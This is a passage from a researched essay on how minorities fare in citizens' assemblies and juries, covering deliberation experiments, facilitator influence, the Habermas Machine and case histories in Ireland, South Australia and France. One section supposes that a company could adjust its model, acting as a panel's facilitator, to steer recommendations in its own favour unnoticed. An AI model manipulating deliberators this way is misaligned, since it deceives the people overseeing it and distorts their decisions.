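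Opponents of immigration in mixed groups moved from 4.33 to 6.12 on a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores mean more favourable views. Opponents who talked only to other opponents also became more favourable, by 0.67 points, contrary to Sunstein's prediction that they would become more hostile. Supporters in mixed groups did not change on average. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable, which was the only sign of polarization.

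Part of the 0.67-point shift could be a statistical effect, because people chosen for low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. But in that case the supporters should also have moved back towards the middle, and they didn't. A more serious problem is that 97 of the 183 invited opponents stayed away, and they were more hostile to immigration than those who came. The like-minded groups of opponents were therefore milder than they should have been, and there were only five such groups.

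The published version, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), concludes that the rules of deliberation can reduce the harm done by discussion among like-minded people. That interpretation is reasonable, but every group had the same rules and a moderator, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017), in *Talking with like-minded people*, used the same 207 participants to study equality in discussion. People with more resources were more active in both kinds of group, but those with fewer resources felt the discussion was more equal when everyone broadly agreed.

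Members of these Finnish groups shared an opinion, but not necessarily a disadvantage. Disabled people or Black users who meet separately may disagree a great deal, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did. Such disagreement makes polarization less likely. If five Black panel members spent the first morning together, they could also discover where they differed and bring several positions to the others, who might otherwise take the first speaker's view as the community's.

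None of these experiments followed a group from a separate meeting into a mixed one, so the step that matters most for influence remains untested. The other members might listen more closely to people who arrive prepared, or they might see them as a faction. Some evidence also favours inclusive discussion. In *Deliberative structures and their impact on voting under economic conflict*, Brandts found more trust and more cooperative voting under the most inclusive discussion structure than under the least inclusive. But honesty and cooperation declined as the exchanges went on, and disrespectful language made the decline worse.

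### Black members in the jury pool

Court juries are lay panels that make binding decisions. Courts call people largely at random, and lawyers then remove some of them before the trial. A jury's final make-up therefore partly reflects the case, so simply comparing juries with and without Black members would be misleading.

The economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson avoided this problem in a 2012 study of more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. They compared the jury pools called on different days, as they stood before lawyers removed anyone. Chance mostly determined which pool a defendant faced. A typical pool had 27 members, and about 40 per cent of the pools had no Black member.

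| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants far more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member, and most of those pools had only one or two. This is some of the best evidence that a very small number of minority members can change an outcome.

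It isn't clear how the change came about. A Black member of the pool might join the jury and argue or vote differently. Or the lawyers might use a challenge to remove that person, leaving one fewer for others, which could change the jury even if it stayed all white. Citizen panels have no such challenges. The study also divides a modest number of trials into four groups, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than estimated. Conviction rates became more equal partly because more white defendants were convicted, so the gain was in equal treatment, not simply leniency.

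The same economists found a related pattern in Harris County, Texas, in 2022. Residents of mostly white and wealthy neighbourhoods were over-represented on juries there. On days when chance made this imbalance larger, juries were more likely to convict Black defendants and gave them longer sentences. The researchers estimated that equal representation would halve the median sentence for Black defendants.

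Changing who decides can also hurt a minority. In Gothenburg, Sweden, political parties appoint lay judges, and the court assigns them to cases at random. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson found that defendants with Arabic-sounding names were considerably more likely to be convicted when one of their judges belonged to the nationalist Sweden Democrats. These lay judges pulled centrist colleagues towards their position. Some judges also dropped dissents that could no longer change the verdict, so decisions looked more united than they were. A citizen panel chosen by lottery will sometimes include members who are hostile to a minority, and they can also persuade other members.

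In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Samuel Sommers studied how six-person mock juries discussed a sexual assault case against a Black defendant. Half the juries were all white, and the others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries talked for longer (about 50 minutes compared with 38), covered more of the facts and made fewer errors about them.

Part of this difference came from the white jurors. Those in mixed groups mentioned more facts, made fewer mistakes and were more willing to discuss racism than those in all-white groups. Even before the discussion began, about a third of the white jurors in mixed groups thought the defendant guilty, compared with half of those in all-white groups. Knowing that they would have to talk to Black jurors seems to have made them more careful.

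Even if they say nothing, members of a minority may therefore make the majority think harder. But the defendant in this case was Black, and the Black jurors were easy to recognise. A panel member's religion, sexuality or disability may not be visible, and the others might then behave as if nobody from that group were there.

### Unanimity and the holdout juror

In another set of mock trials, published in 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington required either 8, 10 or all 12 jurors to agree. Juries that needed fewer votes finished sooner, often shortly after they reached the required number. Jurors changed their minds more often when the verdict had to be unanimous. Members of small factions spoke less when fewer votes were needed, which fits the five-person experiment, where the voting rule affected who spoke, well before anyone voted.

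Minority members can speak more and still usually lose. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1960s study of real American juries, the side with a majority on the first ballot got its verdict in about nine cases out of ten. A unanimity rule gets holdouts a hearing, but it also gives the other jurors a strong reason to pressure them.

The United States Supreme Court considered the connection between unanimity and race in *Ramos v. Louisiana* in 2020. A jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and he received life without parole. Only Louisiana and Oregon still allowed non-unanimous convictions. The Court ruled six to three that the constitutional right to a jury trial requires a unanimous verdict for any serious crime.

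Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion for the Court rested mainly on history, because juries had to be unanimous when the United States adopted its Bill of Rights. He also described the origin of Louisiana's rule allowing non-unanimous verdicts, which was introduced at an 1898 convention whose leaders openly aimed at white supremacy. They could no longer exclude Black people from juries by law, so they removed the influence of the few who might be present by making it possible to convict without their votes.

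Justice Brett Kavanaugh went further in a separate opinion, arguing that such rules still had this effect, especially on a jury with only one or two Black members. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, replied that both states had later readopted their rules in different circumstances, and that the original motives should not decide the case. Alito's point concerns the law and doesn't change the fact that a ten-to-two rule lets a jury overrule two Black members, whatever the motive for adopting it.

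### From a verdict to a policy

The strongest reason for caution about applying this to citizen panels is that deadlock affects juries and panels differently. If a jury deadlocks, the defendant, who has the most to lose, is not convicted, although the state may try again. When a panel deadlocks, either the existing policy stays, even if it harms the minority, or whoever commissioned the panel decides alone.

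Unanimity is also much harder to reach in a large group. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a recommendation after discussion, all 12 members of a jury would accept it 54 per cent of the time, but all 100 members of a panel would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Jurors mostly choose between fixed verdicts, whereas panel members can rewrite a proposal and would probably water it down until nobody objected. A company could not work out how to set its filter from a vague sentence about respecting all communities.

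Jurors also decide about one person, who is in the room with a lawyer, whereas a citizen panel may decide about a minority that has no member on the panel and no witness before it. No voting rule can make up for this lack of representation.

A panel could still use unanimity at its small tables, where the evidence for it is more relevant. For instance, a table could submit its summary only after every member agreed that it fairly reported their view, including any disagreement. One member could then insist on being recorded without being able to block the panel's decision. This would copy the part of the unanimity rule that got outnumbered women to speak, though none of these experiments tested this arrangement.

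Panels could also require more votes for recommendations that take protection away from a minority than for those that add it, much as a criminal trial favours the defendant, whose identity is clear from the start. The slur case is harder because a looser filter protects Black users who have reclaimed the word but exposes other Black users to more abuse. The panel would first have to decide, by an ordinary vote, which of these groups the higher threshold was meant to protect.

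## Facilitators: how much the person or software in charge changes the result

The facilitator of a small group usually writes up its discussion, and also makes many smaller decisions that affect an outnumbered member long before any vote. The table shows how four of these decisions could help or hurt an outnumbered member of the slur panel.

| Decision | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
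| Who speaks next | Inviting a Black member who has said nothing for an hour | Always taking the first hand up, so that confident people speak most |
| How to summarise a point | Writing "two members said friends use this word affectionately" | Writing "some concern about context" |
| What goes on the list for voting | Including a proposal that only one member supports | Merging it into a more popular proposal |
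| When to close a topic | Waiting until somebody has answered an objection | Moving on once most of the table agrees |

The facilitator's summary probably matters most. On a panel with 12 tables, members learn what was said at the other 11 mainly from the facilitators' notes. Even a helpful decision can also do harm. For example, a facilitator who turns to the only Black member whenever race comes up makes that person speak for a whole community.

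### Facilitators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measured what happens when a facilitator openly favours one option. In autumn 2007 they let 107 students on a politics course at Yale University settle two of its requirements by majority vote. The first choice was between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one. The second was between a single final exam on the whole course and a midterm followed by a narrower final. The results bound the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

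The researchers randomly divided the students into 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as facilitator. They also randomly assigned each facilitator to stay neutral or support one of the options. Facilitators who took sides read out a short scripted statement at the start, middle and end of a 15-minute discussion. They could also nod or shake their heads, but could do nothing else to influence the group. In one script for the long paper, the facilitator argued that finding ideas is the hardest part of an assignment and that the long paper needed fewer of them. The students then voted by secret ballot.

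| What the facilitator did | Votes for three short papers | Votes for one short and one long paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed neutral | 83% | 17% |
| Argued for three short papers | 97% | 3% |
| Argued for the long paper | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The exam vote followed a similar pattern. The midterm option won 94 per cent of the vote when facilitators were neutral and 74 per cent when the facilitator argued against it. When the facilitator argued for it, nobody voted for the alternative.

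Neither final decision changed, because both majorities were large and different facilitators argued for different sides. But if a class had been split 60 to 40 and every facilitator had supported the smaller side, a shift of 20 points would have reversed the result. A facilitator who sided with the majority also left the minority with almost no votes, although the evidence for that effect is weaker because the minority had so few votes to begin with.

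These estimates are less precise than they look because Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 votes as independent, even though everyone in a group heard the same facilitator and one another. Each script combined an endorsement with an argument, so we can't tell whether students deferred to the facilitator or found the argument convincing. The distinction matters for minorities, since a facilitator may help the panel by supplying an argument that nobody present has made.

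The researchers also randomly assigned some groups a speaking rule that gave everyone a chance to speak before anybody spoke twice and limited the time for each turn. In the vote on papers, the rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points, nearly as much as a facilitator arguing for that option did. The rule had no clear effect on the exam vote, perhaps because very few students started on the losing side.

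The stakes were higher in a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa. After a military coup, the government invited citizens to meet at 56 sites in 2004 and discuss how the country should spend its money. The organisers randomly selected discussion leaders from a pool of people in government services and civil society organisations, then randomly assigned them to 148 groups of about 15 to 20 people. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) found that who led each group accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers.

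The answers also tended to match the leaders' own preferences. However, the researchers asked for these preferences about a week after the meetings, when some leaders might have adopted their group's view or reported it as their own to look effective. Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, showed that ignoring this problem could considerably exaggerate the effect of leaders' preferences. Under their weakest assumptions, the data were consistent with no effect. Their criticism doesn't affect the finding about the leaders' identity, because the organisers knew who had led each group.

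### Trained and neutral facilitators

Neither experiment tested the kind of facilitator that a well-run assembly hires. The Yale facilitators had instructions to take sides, and the leaders in São Tomé were officials and activists who may have cared about the budget.

Studies of neutral facilitators have found smaller effects. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss what the country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. They found no evidence that facilitators or other group members had skewed the results. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2009 experiment by Farrar and colleagues in which active and passive facilitators, none of whom expressed an opinion, produced no robust differences in policy views.

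The 20-point shift is therefore a rough estimate of how much influence a facilitator can have by taking sides. It is probably much too high for a facilitator who tries to stay neutral, and may be too low for one with real power over the participants. In early 2009, Spada attended meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw facilitators shout, interrupt and manipulate the agenda. Some warned that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

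Professional facilitators may also have a preference they don't notice. Spada and Vreeland suggest that people trained in conflict resolution may favour agreement, and that this could partly explain why deliberative polls produce so little polarization. If they are right, the moderators may also partly explain the low levels of domination in those polls. A facilitator who wants everyone to get along might hurry past an objection that one person cares about deeply. This is speculation, but the experiments wouldn't have detected it, because they measured opinions and votes and didn't compare facilitators' notes with what people had said.

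### Software that runs the discussion

A computer program has no stake in a city budget, and it can apply the same speaking rule at every table. Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform runs small video discussions with an automated moderator, a speaker queue and a timed agenda. But a queue helps quiet members less than the strict rule at Yale, because it only gives a turn to people who ask for one.

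The Citizens' Parliament in Finland directly compared automated and human moderators. Its organisers recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 and randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation. Everyone discussed two citizens' initiatives on drugs and two on fuel prices and taxes, in groups of about ten. They all received the same briefing material and could question experts. Grönlund and Herne report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that under all three arrangements participants learned about the issues, became less polarized and shifted their views in the same direction, with only slight differences in degree.

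Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that support for legalising cannabis rose and support for lifting the excise duty on diesel fell. The organisers also found the automated version considerably cheaper, which could let a commissioner pay for more tables or panels.

This is good evidence that an automated moderator needn't change the overall result, but weaker evidence about minorities. People who use illegal drugs had a lot at stake in two of the four initiatives, but average opinions can't show whether those people felt able to speak. Each arrangement also had only about 22 groups, if the organisers divided people evenly, so the study could have missed modest differences.

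Other software tries to change who speaks or which arguments come up. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* reports that such agents increased women's contributions, in research on gender equality in Afghanistan. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which groups of four or five people held ten-minute discussions. A bot introduced an argument with the words "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation. Groups with the bot covered a wider range of arguments, even when the researchers told them it was an AI.

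Such a bot could help an affected minority that has no member in the discussion. But two of the researchers wrote this bot's explanations after sorting arguments from a survey. If nobody in a small community had answered the survey, the bot would probably have missed that community's arguments too.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes over more of the facilitator's work, because it writes the group's statement. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

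1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system counts these predictions as votes and shows the participants the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and another count picks the winner.
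5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants never talk to one another. This removes some of the social pressure on an outnumbered member, but it also keeps the others from getting to know and trust that person.

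The way the system counts votes also affects minorities. It compares statements by how many people prefer each one, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose three members of the slur panel want to flag every use of the word and two want an exception for friendly use. All five score two drafts from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (ideal).

| Draft | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total score | Lowest score |
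|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flag every use | 7 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| B: flag all but clearly friendly uses | 6 | 5 | 28 | 5 |

Draft A wins a ranked vote by three to two, but Draft B would win if the system added up the scores or chose the draft whose lowest score was highest. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine could use either of those rules. They prefer rankings, partly because people can gain an advantage under score-based rules by exaggerating how they feel. They also point out that an organiser could adjust the count to give a minority more weight. That would be a political decision, and the panel should know about it before anyone starts writing.

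### Minority weight and minority support

In the 2024 study, the researchers measured how far each group statement leaned towards the minority's view. A program turned every opinion and statement into a position on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the weight w in this equation:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first winning statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, above the minority's share of the group, but the statements were still closer to the majority's opinions.

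The participants, however, moved towards the majority, which gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority gained them in 20 to 26 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random changes of mind would tend to shrink a majority, which has more members to lose. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority. Good arguments could have caused the shift, or people may have changed their minds on learning that they were outnumbered. Either way, a minority could lose votes even when the statement gives its views more space.

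Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus. Outside raters thought the machine was better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

These results all concern opinion minorities. A group of five will usually include no one from a small demographic minority, so that minority will have nobody there to offer a critique. A group can still move in an absent minority's favour. The researchers also ran a three-session online assembly with 200 people, recruited by the Sortition Foundation to match the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. That analysis was exploratory, and the assembly heard no expert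 witnesses.

### Criticism and newer work

Later work has mostly disputed the system's purpose rather than its figures. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites two critics. Volpe argued in 2025 that building a system to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think that organisers should steer a discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the system's goal, training data and method of counting all contain choices about what deliberation is for. This criticism resembles Lynn Sanders's complaint about the search for common ground. It seems fair to me, although a statement can also describe a disagreement, and Tessler and colleagues think that some participants may have endorsed their statement because it did.

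Two of the developers acknowledged a risk that such a system could favour majority opinions, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*. In the developers' 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people from under-represented groups, people who struggle to explain their views, and people who write in non-standard English. The machine might then often cast a Black member's vote wrongly, even though that vote has equal weight. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

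They also describe how the system might serve 1,000 people. It would write statements for 100 groups of ten, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. Participants could check the statements at every stage. But if one person in each group held a certain view and every first statement left it out, a view held by 100 people would be lost before the second stage.

More evidence should come from Finland. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment from spring 2026 with about 400 university students. The experiment varies whether groups use AI to learn about the topic and to bring different viewpoints together. Its measures include knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion, so it may reveal more about the average participant than about an outnumbered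 one.

### When a panel on AI uses AI

A panel that oversees an AI company could end up using that company's model as its facilitator. Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine, also develops the Gemini models that such a panel might have to judge. In the slur case, a model that treated every use of the word as abuse might also soften or leave out what the Black members said about it, and the panel's records would then be distorted by the same fault it had met to discuss.

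The company would also have an interest in the result. It could adjust the model to favor recommendations that cost it little, and members who saw only well-written drafts would struggle to notice. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025), a review of ten participation projects OpenAI had funded, encourages alternatives, perhaps from outside the tech industry.

A biased model can shift a panel's vote more than a biased person can, because it can run every table at once. Suppose 12 human facilitators lean in random directions and each typically moves their own table's vote by 20 points. Their biases would partly cancel out, and the whole panel's vote would typically move by about six points (20 ÷ √12). A single model with the same bias at every table would move it by 20 points.

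Organisers may not need the company's model. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their small, specially trained model did this job better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model given only prompts. General models have improved a lot since then, but an independent organiser might still be able to train a small open model that does the job well enough.

### Safeguards

The best-supported safeguard is to let members criticise a summary in private before it is revised. In a separate test, 245 people wrote critiques and then compared statements from two versions of the Habermas Machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They preferred the statements from that version. Because participants wrote critiques before comparing both kinds of statement, the effort of writing doesn't explain their preference. A human facilitator could collect written comments in the same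 way, but the researchers tested the critique round only with software.

A rule that everyone gets a turn before anyone speaks twice is easy to apply and check. The evidence for it comes from one of the two votes at Yale.

Organisers can also assign facilitators to tables at random, as they did in São Tomé. This makes it harder for an interested party to place a sympathetic facilitator at a particular table, and individual leanings should partly cancel out across tables. It won't help if most of the available facilitators lean the same way, or if one model facilitates every table. Organisers should therefore ask facilitators about their views beforehand, and could use models from several developers. None of these experiments tested whether minorities did better under random assignment than under the usual methods.

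Spada and Vreeland recommend warning members that a facilitator may influence them, and using several facilitators with different opinions when the stakes are high. Research on persuasion supports both ideas, since people resist a message more when they know its purpose, and opposing messages can offset each other. No one has properly tested either idea on a citizen panel.

Published transcripts are also untested as a protection for minorities. They would let outsiders check whether "some concern about context" was a fair summary of what two members had said. For an AI facilitator, the organisers could also publish the instructions, rejected drafts and predicted rankings. But if a table had only one Black member, readers could probably work out who had described using the word with family, even without a name. That member should be able to see the transcript before it is published and remove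 identifying details.

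## Case histories: assemblies whose decisions affected minorities

Experiments usually end when the participants vote, so they can't show whether a minority was better protected afterwards. To find that out, we have to look at what parliaments, and sometimes referendum voters, did with the recommendations of real assemblies. Four assemblies, two in Ireland, one in South Australia and one in France, dealt with questions on which a minority had an unusual amount to gain or lose.

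### Same-sex marriage in Ireland

In 2012 the Irish parliament set up a Convention on the Constitution and gave it eight topics, including same-sex marriage. Its members were 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. A polling company chose the citizens at random from the electoral register and balanced them by gender, age, region, social class and occupation, according to the Convention's *Amending the Constitution to provide for same-sex marriage* (2013). The company did not balance them by sexual orientation, so the number of gay and lesbian citizens on the Convention depended on chance.

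Ireland already offered same-sex couples civil partnership, but a 2011 report cited in Amnesty International Ireland's submission on marriage equality found 169 legal differences between civil partnership and marriage. For example, one partner could lack the legal power to make important decisions about a child the couple were raising together.

The members met for a weekend in April 2013. They had received 1,077 written submissions and a summary of the main arguments. A barrister explained the law, and Jim Sheehan, a professor and family therapist, reviewed research on children with gay or lesbian parents. He said the evidence pointed in a clear direction but did not allow firm conclusions, partly because there were few studies of gay fathers. Each side then had half an hour to present its case. The Gay and Lesbian Equality Network, the campaign group Marriage Equality and the Irish Council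 for Civil Liberties argued for change. Speakers from the Catholic bishops' conference, the Evangelical Alliance and a Catholic order argued against it.

In a secret ballot, 79 per cent of members voted for same-sex marriage and 19 per cent against. Assuming everyone voted, at least two-thirds of the citizens must have been in favour, even if all 33 politicians were too. Members also preferred, by 78 per cent to 17, wording that would require parliament to legislate, rather than wording that would only allow it to. Some feared that the weaker version would leave couples waiting until a parliament was willing to act.

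Members who opposed the change were now an opinion minority, and some asked for a clause to protect religious bodies from having to act against their beliefs and to let faith schools go on teaching the benefits of traditional marriage. Others replied that the constitution already protected these freedoms. The Convention did not vote on the clause, or on a compromise that would have improved the legal recognition of same-sex couples without letting them marry. Its report recorded both discussions, but the dissenters had no visible influence on the recommendation.

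The government had promised to respond within four months of receiving the report. According to MerrionStreet's *Referendum on same-sex marriage to take place in first half of 2015*, it agreed to hold a vote in the first half of 2015. In May of that year, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage. This is the clearest success among the four cases because same-sex couples gained the same constitutional protection as other married couples.

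### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016 a royal commission led by Kevin Scarce, a former governor of South Australia, recommended that the state look into storing other countries' nuclear waste for money. The government then began a consultation that a minister described to the Parliament of South Australia (2016) as the biggest in the state's history. A first citizens' jury of 50 people identified the proposed waste facility as the most significant part of the commission's report. A second jury of about 350 people considered whether to pursue it.

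Aboriginal people make up about 2 per cent of the state's population, so their proportional share would have been about seven seats. They had particular reason for concern because a dump might have gone on their lands, and Britain had tested nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in the state in the 1950s. Green Career's *Weatherill wants dump put to people* reports that Aboriginal jurors and Aboriginal guest speakers both swayed the jury.

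Two-thirds of the jurors rejected the plan "under any circumstances", while the rest would have pursued it on certain conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists three grounds for the refusal: too little information, a lack of Aboriginal consent and doubts about the economic case. As an industry news service, World Nuclear News had little reason to exaggerate the lack of Aboriginal consent. The jurors wrote that the government should accept that "the Elders have said NO". InDaily's *Nuclear citizens’ jury* (2016) quoted this passage and called Aboriginal opposition a key factor. The jurors also thought the state's earlier consultations had not allowed Aboriginal people to give free and informed consent.

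Jay Weatherill, the state's premier, still wanted to put the question to a public vote, but he promised not to impose a dump on Aboriginal communities that didn't want one. His promise covered only his own government and party, and gave those communities no legal veto. The plan never went ahead.

The jury therefore helped Aboriginal people prevent a change, which is usually easier than winning one. It's unclear how much their opposition contributed, because some jurors may have voted no on economic grounds alone. The plan also faced opposition in parliament. linksunten's *Is South Australia’s nuclear dumping plan dead?*, an anonymous repost and so a weak source, reports that the opposition Liberals had rejected it and that, according to the Greens politician Mark Parnell, the government lacked the upper-house votes even to hold a referendum.

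### The care amendment in Ireland

Ireland's 1937 constitution requires the state to try to ensure that mothers don't have to take paid work "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The 2013 Convention recommended making this article gender-neutral, extending it to carers outside the home and promising them "a reasonable level of support", according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention Reports & Recommendations*. An assembly on gender equality, which met in 2020 and 2021, similarly proposed that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community.

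In 2024 the government put a weaker text to a referendum, under which the state would "strive to support" the care that family members give one another. The word "strive" made it doubtful that anyone could enforce the promise in court. The text also left out care in the community, which matters to disabled people who want to live independently and rely on paid assistants rather than relatives. Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on constitutional law, judged that the text arguably placed a greater duty on the state than before but did not give carers meaningful social and economic rights.

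Tom Clonan, an independent senator, led much of the opposition on behalf of disabled people. In *Tom Clonan on why he voted no in the care referendum*, he argued that the government had chosen the word "strive" so that nobody could enforce the promise, and that the amendment would make families primarily responsible for care. He also pointed out that both the assembly and a parliamentary committee had explicitly recommended including care outside the home. In *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (JURIST, 2024), law lecturer Laura Cahillane said that opposition parties and many others had warned the government about confusing wording, but that it had shown little interest in listening.

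Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that 73.9 per cent of voters rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4 per cent. Voters also rejected a separate amendment on the definition of the family. Disabled campaigners seem to have changed some minds. Just before the results, a government figure who had been canvassing told The Irish Times (2024) privately that Clonan's arguments had "really cut through with the public". The Socialist Party, which had at first supported both amendments, credited disabled activists and carers with bringing "new and compelling arguments" to the campaign.

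But people voted no for many reasons. Some of those interviewed in The Irish Times' *No voters have their say* (2024) found the proposals too complicated or couldn't see what difference they would make. One objected that the government had replaced the assembly's "oblige" with "strive". The result doesn't show how voters would have treated the assembly's own recommendation, which was never put to them.

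Disabled people avoided a text that many of them considered harmful, but they gained no new right to support, and the old article about mothers stayed in place. It isn't clear how many disabled people sat on the assembly or how much their evidence shaped its recommendation. But more seats or testimony would probably not have changed the outcome, because the assembly had already recommended much of what the campaigners wanted. They lost it when the government drafted the amendment, which the assembly's members could not control.

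### Assisted dying in France

Of these cases, the French convention on the end of life comes closest to a panel recommending something that a minority feared. Its 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 to consider whether the law on end-of-life care needed to change. Recruiters called randomly generated telephone numbers and balanced the members by sex, age, region, type of urban area, education and occupation. They did not balance for disability, though some members were probably disabled, since disability is common.

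The convention heard from nearly 70 people. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), the public body that organised the convention, lists them by name in *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie*. They included religious leaders, doctors, nurses, philosophers, a campaigner for assisted dying and a leading opponent from the palliative care profession. Members also heard from a patient and a woman who belonged to two associations concerned with motor neurone disease, which severely disables people before it kills them. The list includes no disability-rights organisation, so the organisers had invited people who could describe the suffering that the current law didn't relieve, but not the groups most worried that a new law would put disabled people under pressure to die.

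In February and March 2023 members debated and voted on the options. The main question was whether to allow "active help to die", meaning assisted suicide, euthanasia or both. CESE reports that 75.6 per cent of the 164 who voted said yes and 23.2 per cent said no, which works out at 124 votes to 38. Only 22 per cent wanted access without any conditions beyond the person's own wish.

Disability organisations hadn't testified, but some members raised their concerns. In the report, the 38 opponents warn that disabled and dependent people would be hard to protect from abuse, that some might feel they were a burden, and that help to die could prove easier to arrange than care. The organisers gave these arguments several pages, and one member, Soline Castel, later presented the opponents' case to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The majority also voted for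 safeguards, such as assessing whether the person was capable of making the decision.

An 80 per cent threshold would have blocked the main recommendation. It would also have blocked a proposal to let disabled people stay in the disability support system after age 60, which 75 per cent supported. Some proposals to improve palliative care would have passed, with support above 90 per cent.

Parliament took three more years to pass a law. The final vote in July 2026 was 291 to 241, according to Atlantico's *Euthanasie* (2026), a much narrower majority than in the convention. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August with three reservations. Under one of them, when an adult under legal protection requests help to die, a doctor must ask for and consider the guardian's opinion, according to Kathpress' *Frankreichs Verfassungsrat billigt Sterbehilfe mit Vorbehalten*. The law should take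 effect in early 2027, once the government issues the necessary decrees (24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026)).

Some disabled people strongly oppose assisted dying in France. Les Dévalideuses, a disabled feminist group, argues that the country is offering it while many disabled people still lack the means to live with dignity. In *ONU CDPH France*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities summarised similar complaints about the bill as it stood in 2025. Disabled people's organisations told the committee that parliament had not properly consulted them. They also objected that a patient could make the request orally, without witnesses, and receive help to die in as little as 48 hours, while an appointment at a pain clinic could take up to six months. The committee asked France to assess the bill with disabled people before going further.

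Others disagree. France's national advisory council of disabled people approved the bill, which dismayed some of the organisations that wrote to the UN. The government argued that excluding disabled people from the new right would be discriminatory. France Assos Santé's *L’ouverture d’un droit à l’aide à mourir relève-t-elle d’une démarche validiste ?* (2026), published by a federation of patients' groups, quotes the argument that opposition to ableism can turn into an order to live at all costs. Someone with motor neurone disease who wants help to die belongs to the affected minority as much as a disabled person who fears being pressured into it.

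The law has not taken effect, so the harm its opponents predict is unproven. The stronger criticism is that members heard a warning about disabled people mostly from one another, not from organisations that could draw on experience of living with disability. Testimony from such organisations might have led to stricter safeguards. It is less likely to have reversed the main vote, because 43 of the 124 supporters would have had to change sides just to produce a tie.

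### Why proven harm is hard to find

There seems to be no well-documented case in which an assembly recommended something harmful to a minority, a government carried it out, and researchers measured the damage. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that assemblies endanger minorities. If assemblies regularly did severe, visible harm to well-organised minorities, somebody would probably have recorded it, since such groups have lawyers and press officers.

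But this is weak evidence that assemblies are safe. Governments seldom ask a panel whether to take rights away from a minority, and they often don't act on the recommendations they receive. Evaluations mostly cover the members' experience and the quality of discussion, and they rarely track the effects on a small minority for years afterwards. If a planning panel moved a bus stop beyond the reach of five wheelchair users, people might never connect the problem with the panel. The Bulgarian deliberative poll also shows that a well-informed sample can favour measures as harsh as cutting off power to whole neighbourhoods.

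### Testimony and seats

Minority seats can't directly explain the two favourable results, in Ireland in 2013 and in South Australia, because almost all the votes that protected the minority must have come from people outside it. If 5 per cent of Irish adults were gay or lesbian, their proportional share of the Convention would have been about five members, but about 78 voted for same-sex marriage. In South Australia, Aboriginal people's proportional share would have been seven jurors, but more than 230 jurors rejected the dump.

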